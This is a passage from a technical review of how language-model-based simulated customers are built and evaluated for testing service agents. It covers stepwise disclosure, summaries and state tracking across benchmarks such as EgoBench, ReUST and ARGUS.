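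The hospital figures probably overstate omitted conditions as well. The checker, unlike the simulated user, had access to the correct database query, so it sometimes rejected a user for leaving out details found only in the query, such as the exact diagnosis codes for "hypertension". The figures also exclude errors that an earlier message-by-message check had caught.

How common a failure appears depends heavily on the categories a study uses. Premature disclosure was the most common failure in Jain and Sandhu's benchmark, with 480 cases, compared with 134 in which the customer departed from its goal. Barres and colleagues' guidelines forbid it, but their breakdown doesn't list it separately. Their annotators may have counted it as a turn-structure violation or may not have thought it worth recording.

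### How small error rates add up

A customer has to get every turn right for an episode to be free of errors. If it gets each turn right with probability p, and errors on different turns are independent, the probability of n turns without an error is p^n. For a customer that is right on 99% of turns, an eight-turn episode gives

0.99^8 ≈ 0.923,

so about 92% of episodes are free of errors and 8% contain at least one. At 95% per turn, only 66% are free of errors. For 99% of eight-turn episodes to be free of errors, the customer could make only about one mistake in 800 turns.

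The same formula can estimate per-turn accuracy from the share of conversations with errors. If each of the 20 retail errors in *τ²-Bench* fell in a different conversation, and each conversation had eight customer turns, the simulated customer was right on about 94% of turns and avoided critical errors on about 98.4%. A model can therefore look reliable to someone reading single messages and still make a critical error in about one retail conversation in eight.

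Real errors aren't independent. A customer that has misread its brief will probably act on the misreading more than once, which concentrates errors in fewer episodes and leaves more episodes without any. Turns also differ in difficulty. A customer that makes no errors on seven turns and is right 92% of the time on the eighth, where it has to choose a fallback, also completes 92% of its episodes without an error. Only the fallback decision needs improvement, but an average over all turns wouldn't show that.

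Errors compound most for rules that apply throughout a conversation. Mehri and colleagues count a behavioural rule, such as revealing little about yourself, as broken for good after one lapse, but they count a request as met once the customer has made a sufficient attempt at it. On τ-bench's retail tasks, five prompted models met 96% to 99.6% of main objectives but kept only 37% to 46% of behavioural rules.

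A simulated customer that follows a rule on 92.5% of turns follows it for ten turns in a row only 46% of the time, so the best of these results could come from a lapse on about one turn in 13. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did the scoring, and human annotators agreed with only 73% of its verdicts about these rules.

### Proposed causes

Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, read τ-bench conversations from up to five runs of each task, with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. They report that when simulated customers depart from their instructions, they usually do so late in the conversation. They suggest that this happens because the model has more trouble following its instructions as more messages come after them, and because the latest messages lead it to continue in whatever way seems most likely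 and lose track of the original request.

Both explanations are plausible, but Mishra and colleagues did not test them. A simpler possible explanation is that fallbacks, second requests and the decision to stop all tend to come late, so a simulated customer would make more mistakes towards the end even if its ability to follow instructions stayed constant.

Mehri and colleagues repeated the goal to the simulated customer before every reply, which put it next to the latest message. The customer followed its goal better, which is consistent with distance from the brief being part of the problem, but the result doesn't show whether the cause is the length of the conversation or the influence of recent messages. Adding a record of which parts of the goal were complete generally helped more than repeating the goal alone. Some failures therefore seem to come from losing track of progress, even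 when the customer has just been shown the brief.

A third proposed cause is that models learn to be agreeable when they are trained as assistants. The Meituan team's results fit this explanation, because their simulated customers stayed in character best when the character was cooperative.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this habit in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, once as the user and once as the assistant. They averaged the difference between its activations in the two roles to get a direction that represents the user's role. They could then add this direction to the activations to push the model toward that role.

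The direction pointed modestly away from traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative". Pushing the model along it also made the model more likely to give up. The researchers showed it 735 real conversations turn by turn and asked whether the user would leave. It predicted an exit before the final turn in 48% of conversations without the push and 67% with the strongest push. At best, it picked the turn on which the user actually left in only 5.9% of conversations.

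This is good evidence that an assistant's habits persist in a model playing a user and affect what it does. Jeong and colleagues also found that activity along the user direction weakened as simulated conversations went on, which might help explain why some customers start to sound like agents. But they measured resemblance to real users and did not test whether a customer keeps to a brief. None of these studies has shown that agreeableness makes a customer accept store credit. A direct test would give customers the same brief, have agents press an unwanted alternative on them, and compare how often they gave in with and without the push.

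## Splitting the task into ordered steps and raising one per turn

Many briefs contain several requests. A simulated customer with all of them in its prompt may state them together, raise them in the wrong order or forget one. A general instruction to reveal information gradually doesn't specify what to say next. EgoBench (Liu and colleagues, Ant Group) therefore has the customer split its task into ordered steps and raise one per turn.

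EgoBench's video-based tasks take place in shops, restaurants, kitchens, warehouses and homes. The videos last 10 to 30 seconds, and the agent has 16 to 28 tools, depending on the setting. In a typical task, the agent has to identify an object in the video, look up something the video doesn't show (such as a tax rate), check the result against a condition, and change a cart, order or list accordingly. It succeeds only if it makes every tool call in a reference solution and leaves the database in the same final state. An episode can last ten turns, though the reference solutions need at most five.

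### The procedure

On each turn, the customer receives its brief, a description of what it does in the video, a short summary of the conversation so far and the agent's latest reply. It then follows this procedure:

1. Split the brief into ordered steps.
2. Use the summary to find the first unfinished step.
3. Decide from the agent's latest reply whether that step is now finished.
4. If it isn't, write a message about the same step. If it is, raise the next step and nothing else.
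5. If no steps are left, send the stop signal.

The customer outputs only its message. It doesn't pass its list of steps on to the next turn, so it has to work the list out again each time.

The simulated customer can't see the database, so it also has to judge from the agent's replies whether a step is finished. In one published run, the customer asked whether the two bottles it was holding tasted bitter. The agent replied that neither appeared among the products listed as bitter, then offered to look up their exact taste. The customer asked the same question again, almost word for word, apparently because it treated the offer as a sign that the step was unfinished.

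The procedure has no separate instruction for steps the agent can't carry out, so the customer may keep asking. In a kitchen task, the customer wants a green ingredient added to the first recipe on the menu if it hasn't expired, but none of the agent's tools can add an ingredient to a recipe. In its sixth message, the customer asked the agent to add the ingredient or "propose a valid workaround", which suggests that an earlier attempt had failed. The agent then added a different recipe, which contained asparagus, to the menu. The asparagus had expired the day before, so the agent should have left the menu unchanged. Liu and colleagues present this as the agent's error, and the agent did misread the date, but the customer also encouraged the unwanted change by offering to accept a workaround, which the brief doesn't mention.

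### A wine task, turn by turn

In one retail task, a shopper on a budget is holding two bottles of wine, one with a gold cap. The brief contains three steps:

- The agent should give the prices of the two bottles and the total for one of each.
- It should search for wines from the same country as the gold-capped bottle that cost less than 150 yuan, and add the cheapest to the cart. If several tie for the lowest price, it should add one of each. If there are none, it should add the two bottles the shopper is holding.
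- It should calculate the taxes and fees for everything in the cart.

In the published run, the customer began correctly by giving its user ID, describing the bottles and asking only for the two prices and the total. The agent identified the wines as Mouton Cadet and Riunite Moscato, quoted discounted prices of 72 and 31.50, for a total of 103.50, and offered to add both wines to the cart.

This finished the first step. The customer correctly ignored the offer and moved on to the search, because its task calls for these bottles only if the search finds nothing. But it also asked for the taxes and fees in the same message, which broke the rule of one step per turn.

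The agent replied that Mouton Cadet was French, added a French wine costing 88 to the cart, and reported 112.82 in taxes and fees. If the customer had followed the procedure, it would have waited until this point to ask for the taxes and fees, then sent the stop signal after the agent answered.

Combining the two steps did no visible harm, since the agent dealt with both. It failed the task because it never established where the gold-capped bottle came from. Its tools can list a country's products but can't look up a single bottle's origin, and Mouton Cadet was missing from the list of French products it had just retrieved. The real Mouton Cadet comes from Bordeaux, so the agent probably relied on general knowledge. The customer didn't know the country either, so it could not have caught the mistake even if it had split the task differently.

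### Why the customer states both branches of a condition together

The wine search is a single step even though it includes a condition and two possible purchases. The customer's message about it was more than 70 words long. The customer could have sent a shorter message asking whether any wines qualify, waited for the answer and then chosen what to buy.

The rule about stating both branches at once forbids this. Liu and colleagues design each task so that each branch changes the database differently. If the customer hears the result and then asks for the right bottle, the agent can reach the correct final state without applying the condition.

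A condition therefore has to stay in the same step as the lookup it depends on, but the customer doesn't always split the brief this way. In another published wine task, the agent should check the price of the bottle in the customer's left hand. If it is below 200 yuan, the agent should check the tax rate of the other bottle, which determines which one to buy. The customer asked for the price in one turn and was told 90. In its next message, it said the price was below 200, asked about the tax rate, and gave both possible purchases. It had therefore made the price comparison itself and left only the tax rate comparison to the agent.

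In the bitter wine task, the customer followed the rule but sounded odd. The brief lists different purchases depending on whether both bottles, one bottle or neither is bitter. The agent had already said neither was bitter, but the customer still recited all three possibilities. A real shopper would have asked for the bottle in their right hand, the purchase the brief lists for that case.

### When to release the next piece of information

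EgoBench's customer raises a new request when the previous one is finished. The table compares this rule with the disclosure rules of τ²-Bench and τ-bench at the point in the wine task where the agent has given the two prices.

| Trigger for releasing information | Used in | What the customer does next | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous step is finished | EgoBench, *PrefIx* | Asks for the search | It moves on after a false report that a step is finished |
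| The agent asks | *τ²-Bench* | Waits for a question such as "Anything else?" | The agent may never ask |
| The model judges the information relevant | τ-bench | Asks for the search, unless it already did so along with the prices | The timing varies from run to run |

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the first trigger in the table to test how well agents adapt to users' habits. Its simulated user raises one concrete step per turn and moves on when the agent completes it. A step may need several tool calls, such as opening a folder and renaming a file in it. The user must not summarise the whole task or combine several actions in one request.

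Some of the 31 preferences that Li and colleagues give their simulated users conflict with the rule of raising one step per turn. A user who likes a fast pace may state the entire task in one message, and one who prefers to approve actions in batches has to present several of them as a single request. Real customers sometimes talk this way, but it means the same base prompt can produce very different amounts of information in the first turn.

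It works well to hold a request until the previous step is finished, and to hold facts such as a user ID until the agent asks, which it will do when it needs them. *PrefIx* combines the two for users who have a preference about how the agent collects information. These users start with a deliberately vague request and supply the missing values only after the agent asks.

EgoBench is less consistent about whether the agent must ask for facts. In its standard mode, the customer has to give its user ID in the first message, although Liu and colleagues say an agent should learn to ask for it. In a run with a more difficult customer, the agent had to ask.

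The business also has to be able to settle each step separately. Yusuf Rossi's two exchanges, for example, should be one step, because the shop allows only one exchange per order.

### Who draws up the list of steps

The designer can fix the steps in advance or let the model find them in the brief. Agenda-based simulators used fixed lists, as do some newer tests. Li and colleagues took their tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with scripted user turns. They had a language model merge these turns into a single, more general instruction. The instruction had to keep every detail the tools would need and any order that mattered, but it no longer specified what the user should say in each turn. During the conversation, the simulated user split the instruction into turns again.

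They did this to leave room for different styles of conversation. A scripted turn is also awkward when the agent does something unexpected, such as finishing two steps at once or asking about a later one. A model that works out the steps as it goes can skip a request the agent has already handled.

The disadvantage is that the split can vary between conversations. Liu and colleagues publish two conversations based on the bitter wine brief, one with the standard customer and one with the difficult customer, both of whom had the same step procedure. The standard customer asked about the taste, then requested the conditional purchase and a nutritional total for the cart in one message. The difficult customer asked for the total in a separate message after the purchase.

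A customer that works the steps out again also rewords them. The brief's instruction is to buy two bottles of the cheaper wine if both are bitter, but the standard customer asked the agent to add "the cheaper one". This made no difference because neither wine was bitter, but if both had been, the agent could have added the wrong number of bottles to the cart.

A designer could combine the approaches by numbering the steps in the brief and letting the model decide only when each step is finished and how to word it. A program could then check which step each message belonged to. This should prevent the customer from merging steps or changing their boundaries, though it would still depend on the model's judgement of the agent's replies. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared fixed steps with steps the model identifies itself.

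### Does the customer do the agent's planning?

If the simulated customer gives the steps one at a time and in the right order, the agent doesn't have to divide up the task or remember what remains. A weak agent could then score well in testing but fail with a person who explains everything at once.

EgoBench has three modes that bear on this objection:

- In Dynamic Easy mode, the customer follows the step procedure and behaves normally.
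- In Dynamic Hard mode, it follows the same procedure but is impatient and vague, may misperceive what is in the video, and ends each message with a remark that has nothing to do with the task.
- In Static mode, it states the whole task in one message, which ends by telling the agent not to ask anything and to finish before replying.

The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each agent made all the required tool calls and left the database in the correct state.

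| Agent model | Easy | Hard | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.21 | 27.03 | 41.60 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 24.84 | 17.23 | 8.30 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 24.68 | 15.93 | 26.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 24.03 | 16.60 | 16.79 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22.26 | 15.04 | 18.86 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Omni | 12.52 | 5.03 | 4.59 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 11.23 | 11.95 | 16.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.27 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Five of the eight models did better when the customer raised one step at a time. Qwen3.6-Plus succeeded three times as often in Easy mode as in Static mode. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest model, did better when given the whole task at once, and so did GLM-5V-Turbo, one of the weakest. Doubao's difference is too small to mean much.

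Liu and colleagues had expected Static mode to be easier, because the agent doesn't have to draw information out of the customer. They offer two explanations for the results. The customer does some of the planning for the agent by presenting one requirement per turn, and it can correct mistakes as they happen, for example when it asks for a sweet wine and the agent proposes a bitter one.

Qwen3.6-Plus made 55% of the required tool calls in Easy mode but only 25% in Static mode, which fits the explanation that it loses track of parts of a long request when planning. But Static mode also removes the customer's corrections, and an agent that asks a question fails the task. A model that habitually checks details with the customer would therefore lose points even if it planned perfectly. Liu and colleagues also calculated the scores from the episodes each model completed, which may not cover exactly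 the same tasks in every mode.

Gemini made all the required calls slightly more often in Easy mode (47.1% of episodes) than in Static mode (43.8%), so the steps may have helped it a little too. But the database still ended up wrong in 23% of the Easy episodes where it made all those calls, compared with 5% in Static mode. In these episodes it must have made changes that the task did not call for. GLM and Doubao show the same pattern.

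A longer conversation gives an agent more opportunities to make unwanted changes. The agent may act on a request before hearing the rest, or repeat an action because the customer asks again. The customer may also have requested something outside its brief, as in the kitchen task. Liu and colleagues average their error analysis over the three modes, so it can't show which of these happened most often.

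Two further conditions would separate the effect of splitting the task from the effect of correcting mistakes. In one, the customer would state the whole task at the start but still answer questions and correct mistakes. In the other, the customer would raise one step at a time and never correct anything. If Qwen3.6-Plus did badly in the first and well in the second, its problem would be planning.

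In Zhao and colleagues' payment tasks, by contrast, the agent did much better when it had all the information from the start. The two results are compatible because the payment agent had to ask the right questions to get the missing facts, whereas EgoBench's customer volunteers each new request as soon as the previous one is finished. Gradual disclosure can therefore make a test harder or easier, depending on whether the agent has to ask.

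The way a brief describes the task also affects how much planning is left to the agent. EgoBench's briefs are close to a list of instructions for the agent (query these prices, search for these wines, add the cheapest), so even a customer who states everything at once supplies much of the plan. In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which generates training tasks for service agents, the simulated customer states only a high-level goal, and the agent has to divide the task up itself.

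Zeng and colleagues write these briefs by first having two language models work through a task together. One plays a client who chooses a goal and makes requests bit by bit, sometimes wording them ambiguously or changing its mind. The other plays a consultant who knows the policy and operates the database. Zeng and colleagues then turn the conversation into a task description that keeps the client's goals and conditions but removes everything about the procedure, such as tool names and internal identifiers.

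One of their example policies covers business travel. An employee might ask for a flight to a client meeting and a hotel that the company will reimburse. The agent has to work out that it must create a travel request first, that a flight over $1,000 needs a manager's approval, and that the hotel must be on a list of preferred vendors. The employee can still mention the flight and the hotel in separate messages without revealing these requirements.

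A brief of this kind is harder for the simulated customer to follow when it has to decide whether a step is finished. EgoBench's shopper asked for two prices and a total, and could easily tell that it had them. But if an employee asks for a flight, the agent may say it has created a booking, and the employee has to notice that the manager hasn't approved it yet.

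## Keeping track of what has been done

An employee who notices that a manager hasn't approved a flight also has to remember this until the approval comes. In most benchmarks, the only thing that helps a simulated customer remember is the transcript. On every turn it rereads the conversation, works out which requests the agent has settled and which fallbacks it has used up, and writes its next message, all in a single pass. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, call such a customer stateless and describe it as

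u_t ~ π(G, H_{t−1}, a_t),

where u_t is the customer's next message, π is the language model, G is the brief, H_{t−1} is the earlier conversation and a_t is the agent's latest reply. A stateful customer also keeps a record S, which a procedure Φ updates before each message:

S_t = Φ(S_{t−1}, G, H_{t−1}, a_t), then u_t ~ π(S_t, G, H_{t−1}, a_t).

The record can be a short running summary of what is finished and how it turned out, or a structured state that holds the same kind of information in fixed fields.

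### Why the transcript is a poor record

A transcript contains everything both sides wrote, but it doesn't list what is left to do. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* includes a conversation in which the simulated customer should request up to five car models, one at a time, until a taxi is available. The agent's replies named only the task and whether it had succeeded, so the customer could work out which models were left only by comparing its own requests with its instructions. After three failures, it gave up on the taxi and moved on to the restaurant, although two models remained.

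Language models have trouble with long conversations in other roles too. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, given either in one complete instruction or bit by bit over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came bit by bit, and a model that made a wrong assumption early on tended not to recover. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found in a similar experiment with maths problems that removing the model's earlier replies from its context partly restored performance. Those replies had often distracted or confused it.

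The models in these experiments were answering a user who held back information. A simulated customer has its whole brief from the start, so the 39% figure may not apply to it. But its context also includes its own earlier messages, and a mistaken one could mislead it in the same way.

### EgoBench's three-sentence summary

The customer in EgoBench never sees the transcript. After every exchange, a separate model call named the Summarizer reads the brief, the customer's last message, the agent's reply to it and the old summary, and writes a new summary. The customer then writes its next message with the help of this summary. Apart from the video description, which only the customer sees, the two steps are

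S_t = Φ(S_{t−1}, G, u_{t−1}, a_t), then u_t ~ π(S_t, G, a_t).

The history H has disappeared from both.

Liu and colleagues limit the summary to three sentences covering only completed actions, confirmed information and the latest exchange. They prompt the Summarizer not to infer intentions, predict anything or recommend a next step, so the simulated customer still has to work out what to do next. The Summarizer must also leave out anything unrelated to the task, including the irrelevant remarks the customer makes in the difficult mode, such as one about having checked discounts last week.

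An error in the summary can make the customer skip a step or repeat one. Under its instructions, the customer must treat everything in the summary as done and must not ask for it again. Suppose the agent in the wine task offers to add the cheapest French wine, and the summary records the wine as added. The customer would move on to the taxes and fees, and the wine would never be added to the cart. If the agent does add the wine but the summary omits this, the customer may ask again and end up with two bottles.

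The customer could notice a wrong entry if the agent's latest reply contradicted it, but it has no access to earlier messages. The Summarizer receives only the last exchange and its own previous summary. An error made on the second turn will therefore probably persist until something in the conversation exposes it. The same error can also mislead the model that reviews the customer's messages (described in a later section), because that model receives the summary too.

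The simulated customer that asked twice whether its two wines were bitter may have repeated the question because of a gap in its summary. Its second message opened with "Hi", as if the conversation were just beginning. The published log doesn't include the summaries, so it's also possible that the agent's offer to look up the exact taste prompted the repeated question.

A summary may also preserve something the customer made up. The customer who insisted that its second bottle was black had already called it black in its first message, which it could no longer see when it wrote its second message. The summary may have recorded the colour as a fact. The Summarizer doesn't receive the video's description, so it couldn't check. Or the customer may have misread the description the same way twice.

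Liu and colleagues compared a single model playing the customer against their full arrangement, which adds the Summarizer and the reviewer. They did not test the Summarizer separately, so its own effect on fidelity is unknown.

### Five hundred workflows with scripted outcomes

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, by researchers at Amazon and IIT Palakkad, compares several kinds of record on the same tasks. The researchers built 500 travel-booking workflows with three levels:

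- A task is a major piece of work, such as booking a hotel. The customer can't start the next task until the current one succeeds.
- A method is a way of completing a task. If every train is full, for example, the customer may have to book a taxi instead.
- A step is one concrete request, such as a train at 7 am. The customer tries a method's steps in order until one succeeds.

In the published example of a brief, a party of four needs a hotel room on Monday or, failing that, on Tuesday or Wednesday. The customer then asks for a train to Cambridge on the day the hotel was free, trying every hour from 6 to 9 am, and books a taxi if there is no train. Another taxi collects the party from the station, one hour after the train's booked time if they took the train, or two hours after the first taxi's booked time if they didn't. Four more tasks follow. Briefs average about 929 words. A program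 writes each one from the workflow, so the same workflow always produces the same text.

The researchers decide in advance which steps will fail. In one case, the hotel is available on the third attempt, all three trains are full, a taxi is available on the third attempt, and a sightseeing booking succeeds on the second. These attempts make up 11 steps and include one forced fallback, a task whose first method fails completely (here, the trains). Workflows in the benchmark have 11 to 38 steps and 0 to 3 forced fallbacks, with 125 workflows for each number of fallbacks.

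The simulated customer has no advance information about which steps will fail. It sends a request, the service agent turns the request into a tool call, and a scripted environment returns success or failure. The agent is always the same model, Amazon's Nova Pro. According to a language model used to check its work, the agent chose the right tool in 99.98% of cases and the right arguments in 99.67%. Nearly every departure from the expected sequence therefore comes from the customer, whereas failed episodes in τ-bench seldom do.

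The main measure is the goal success rate. For workflow i, let N_i be the expected number of tool calls and M_i the number that the conversation produced. Then

success_i = 1 if M_i = N_i and every call has the expected tool and arguments, in the expected order, and 0 otherwise.

The goal success rate is the average of success_i over all 500 workflows. A customer that does everything correctly but then makes one extra request scores 0. If errors were independent and each path had 20 steps, a success rate of 72.6% would mean that the customer got about 98.4% of steps right, and 93.2% would mean about 99.6%.

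### The state before and after a failed request

The researchers' own method, ReUST ("Reasoning + User State Tracking"), is a prompt that makes the customer write a structured state before every message. The agent sees the message but not the state. On the next turn, the customer gets this state back along with the brief and the conversation so far, and writes an updated one.

The table shows two consecutive states from a published run. The customer has just booked a hotel and now needs a train.

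| Field | Before the 06:00 request | After it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Current task | Travel booking | Travel booking |
| Previous turn | Booked a deluxe room for 5 people for 2 nights from Tuesday | Train booking failed for 06:00 on Tuesday |
| Fixed details | London Victoria to Cambridge, 5 people, Tuesday | The same |
| Options | 06:00, 07:00, 08:00, 09:00 | The same |
| Tried | None | 06:00 |
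| Remaining | 06:00, 07:00, 08:00, 09:00 | 07:00, 08:00, 09:00 |
| Next action | Ask for a ticket at 06:00 | Ask for a ticket at 07:00 |

The customer's two messages are identical except for the time. The state lists what remains, so the customer can write the second one without counting its earlier attempts. Tuesday is now among the fixed details, so the customer also doesn't have to look up which day the hotel was free.

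The state is incomplete, however. Both messages ask for air-conditioned class, which appears in neither state. The customer must have taken it from the brief or, in the second case, perhaps from its previous message. An EgoBench customer could also have found it in the brief, but it couldn't have recovered a detail that the agent mentioned several turns earlier if the Summarizer had left it out.

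### What each kind of record is worth

The researchers tested five versions of the prompt on Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba. In this comparison, the agent's replies indicated only success or failure.

| Version | What the customer repeats or records | Goal success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 72.6 |
| Goal reminder | The prompt repeats the whole brief at the end of every turn | 64.2 |
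| Running summary | Every task attempted and its outcome, the current task, the next action | 80.0 |
| State without reasoning | The current task, fixed details, all options, options tried, options remaining | 35.0 |
| ReUST | The same, plus the outcome of the previous turn and the next action | 93.2 |

Repeating the brief made the customer less faithful, whereas Mehri and colleagues found the opposite on other tasks, as an earlier section reported. The researchers who found the drop don't explain it. The cause may be that the repeated brief put some 900 words of instructions between the agent's latest reply and the customer's answer, without indicating how much the customer had already done.

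The running summary raised the rate by 7.4 points. The customer wrote this summary itself and included the next action, which Liu and colleagues forbid, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of EgoBench's Summarizer.

The state without reasoning did far worse than no record. It recorded which options the customer had tried and which remained, but not whether the last attempt had succeeded. In 252 of the 500 runs, the customer booked a taxi and then went on to ask for the remaining car models. It apparently treated the remaining options as tasks to complete, even though the agent had just reported the booking.

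These 252 runs account for more than three-quarters of this version's 325 failures. If the customer had stopped at the first success each time and made no other mistakes in those runs, its success rate would have been 85.4%, higher than the rate with the running summary.

ReUST's state has two fields that the "state without reasoning" version lacks, one for the outcome of an attempt and one for the next action. The experiment therefore doesn't quite support the suggestion in that version's name that ReUST does better because the customer reasons about its state. Testing a version with the outcome but no next action would help to separate the two effects. The clearer practical lesson is that a record of attempts has to include their results.

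### When the agent repeats the details

An agent's replies can also serve as a record. The researchers gave the service agent five styles of reply and left everything else unchanged.

| What the agent's reply contains | Baseline (%) | ReUST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the task and whether it succeeded | 62.8 | 96.0 |
| Only success or failure | 72.6 | 93.2 |
| The details of the attempt it has just made | 92.8 | 94.2 |
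| Every value tried so far with that tool | 82.0 | 90.6 |
| The details of the attempt and, after a failure, one or two alternatives outside the brief | 90.0 | 93.4 |

The baseline customer's success rate ranged from 62.8% to 92.8%, although its language model, prompt and tasks stayed the same. The customer who had given up on booking a taxi after three car models went on to the fourth when the agent repeated which one it had just tried, and the booking succeeded. Of the workflows that failed when the agent named only the task, 82.8% succeeded when it repeated the details.

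The customer did worse when the agent listed every value tried so far than when it repeated only the latest attempt, even though the full list gave the customer an almost complete record. The researchers give no reason. The longer replies may have been harder to read correctly, or the customer may have had trouble comparing two lists.

The agent that suggested alternatives was a limited test of whether simulated customers give in to suggestions. The baseline customer's success rate was only 2.8 points lower with this agent than with one that repeated the details and suggested nothing. The customer seems to have resisted most of the suggestions, though the agent only mentioned the alternatives and didn't press them.

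With ReUST, the success rate stayed between 90.6% and 96.0%, and the standard deviation across the five agent styles fell from 12.4 points to 2.0. When two service agents are compared using an ordinary simulated customer, the customer will be more faithful with an agent that habitually repeats the details of each request than with a terse one, and the first agent may score higher for that reason alone. Testing a simulated customer with only one style of agent can also be misleading. A developer who tested the baseline only with the agent that repeated details would have concluded that the baseline hardly needed a record.

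### Smaller models and longer workflows

ReUST helped three of the four models the researchers tested as customers and hurt the smallest, Qwen3 32B, which completed 25.2% of workflows with the baseline prompt and 16.8% with ReUST. The 95% confidence intervals, ±3.8 and ±3.3 points, don't overlap. DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, rose from 84.6% to 97.4%.

The average for the two medium-sized models rose from 81.0% to 93.6%. Qwen3 235B went from 72.6% to 93.2%, so the other model, Llama 3.3 70B, must have gone from about 89.4% to 94.0%. The detailed comparison of prompts therefore used the model that gained the most from ReUST. The gain doesn't depend on size alone, since the baseline Llama customer did much better than a Qwen model with more than three times as many parameters.

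Qwen3 32B, the small model, may have kept asking after a request had succeeded, the same mistake that the customers with an incomplete state made. On the secondary measures, ReUST raised its share of expected calls with correct arguments from 69.9% to 74.1%, but lowered its score for choosing the right tool from 85.0% to 79.4%. Extra calls could explain this pattern, because they lower the tool score but not the argument score. The researchers don't report how many extra calls the model made, so this explanation is a guess.

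Fidelity fell as workflows got longer, by a similar amount with the baseline and with ReUST. ReUST scored higher at every length.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, labelled the errors in the failed runs of Qwen3 235B with the terse agent. One conversation can contain several errors.

| | Baseline | ReUST |
|---|---|---|
| Failed workflows | 137 | 34 |
| Goal drift | 152 | 22 |
| Early termination | 136 | 34 |
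| Wrong or missing details from an earlier task | 16 | 3 |
| Other | 0 | 2 |

Among failed workflows, goal drift fell from about 1.1 cases per workflow to 0.6. The judge flagged early termination in almost every failed conversation in both conditions, perhaps because a customer that skips a task also ends the conversation with that task unfinished. The 75% decline in early termination therefore follows from the decline in failures and isn't evidence that ReUST improves the decision to stop.

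The researchers attribute much of the improvement to details that depend on earlier tasks, such as the time of a taxi from the station. Across all four models, the share of calls with correct arguments rose from 82.9% to 92.4% for restaurants and from 82.6% to 89.2% for taxis, but hardly changed for hotels and trains. Some of the improvement in the later tasks may come from the customer reaching them more often, because hotels and trains come early in the workflow and calls that the customer never reached count as wrong.

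The study has other limits. All the workflows are about travel. The researchers did not check the judge's labels against human ones, and they left out the most capable models because of cost. The simulated customers also never revisit a completed task, whereas real travellers often change the hotel after seeing the train times. A high goal success rate therefore shows that the simulated customers followed a fixed procedure, but it is little evidence that they behave like real ones.

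### Restricting how the record can change

A ReUST customer rewrites its whole state on every turn, so it can lose an option or alter a detail while copying. Zheng and colleagues also list badly formatted output and confusion about the order of events as risks of this approach. Their system, ARGUS, uses a stack, as Schatzmann and colleagues did in 2007, but a language model decides how to change it.

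Before the conversation, GPT-5.1 turns the brief into a customer profile and a set of tasks, which go on the stack. On each turn, the customer model chooses one or more of four operations:

- PUSH puts a new item on top, such as a question the customer has to answer first.
- POP removes the top item once the agent has dealt with it.
- MODIFY changes an item when one of the brief's conditions applies.
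- WAIT leaves the stack unchanged.

A program carries out these operations. A second model call, which receives the entire stack but focuses on the top item, writes the message. For Ivan Hernandez, who wants to cancel an air purifier, the stack would start with that request. When the agent asked for his name and zip code, the model would push an item for giving them and pop it once the agent had verified him. If the agent then refused to cancel the purifier alone, the model would change the request to cancelling the whole order.

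Zheng and colleagues tested ARGUS on corrected versions of the *τ²-Bench* tasks and on tasks based on MultiWOZ. They had a language model judge each conversation on faithfulness to the brief, compliance with the rules, progress towards the goal and correct format. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates,

score = 4 / (1/S_faith + 1/S_policy + 1/S_goal + 1/S_format),

so one low rate pulls it down sharply. The table compares ARGUS with an ordinary prompted customer and with a method from Mehri and colleagues that rewrites the state of the goal as text.

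| Tasks and customer model | No record | State as text | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 65.8 | 72.5 |
| Retail, Qwen3 32B | 70.7 | 63.6 | 83.9 |
| Retail, Qwen3 235B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 91.3 |
| MultiWOZ, Qwen3 8B | 76.5 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| MultiWOZ, Qwen3 32B | 82.5 | 72.0 | 80.4 |
| MultiWOZ, Qwen3 235B | 88.4 | 82.8 | 91.5 |

On the retail tasks, ARGUS scored highest at every model size. It raised Qwen3 32B's score by 13 points, whereas ReUST had made a model of that size worse at its much longer workflows. On MultiWOZ, however, the two smaller models did slightly better with no record than with ARGUS. Zheng and colleagues report that 8B models have trouble doing several operations in a row without error. Keeping the state as text lowered the score in every case except retail with the 8B model.

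In retail, ARGUS reduced the rate of incomplete goals from 18.5% to 10.6% and the rate of early termination from 8.4% to 6.4%. Violations of the brief's constraints fell the most, from 44.8% to 21.7%, while what the judge categorized as "state confusion" fell only from 3.9% to 3.2%. The stack is therefore probably not the only reason for the improvement. ARGUS also separates the customer's profile from its tasks and uses a separate model call to write the message. When Zheng and colleagues gave the stateless customers equally structured briefs and similar instructions, some of them improved, but ARGUS still scored highest. These results should be read with caution because the same model, Qwen3 235B, was both the service agent and the judge.

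Nothing in ARGUS checks the stack, so if the model pops a request too early, the next message will probably skip it. Other designs restrict what an update can do. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a tracker that splits a τ-bench brief into objectives once, before the conversation. After that, the model can't add objectives and can only mark each one as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error. A completed objective stays completed unless the conversation clearly shows that something has undone it. These labels include the outcome, which was missing from the state without reasoning, but they don't list the options within an objective, so a simulated customer with five car models to try would still have to count them.

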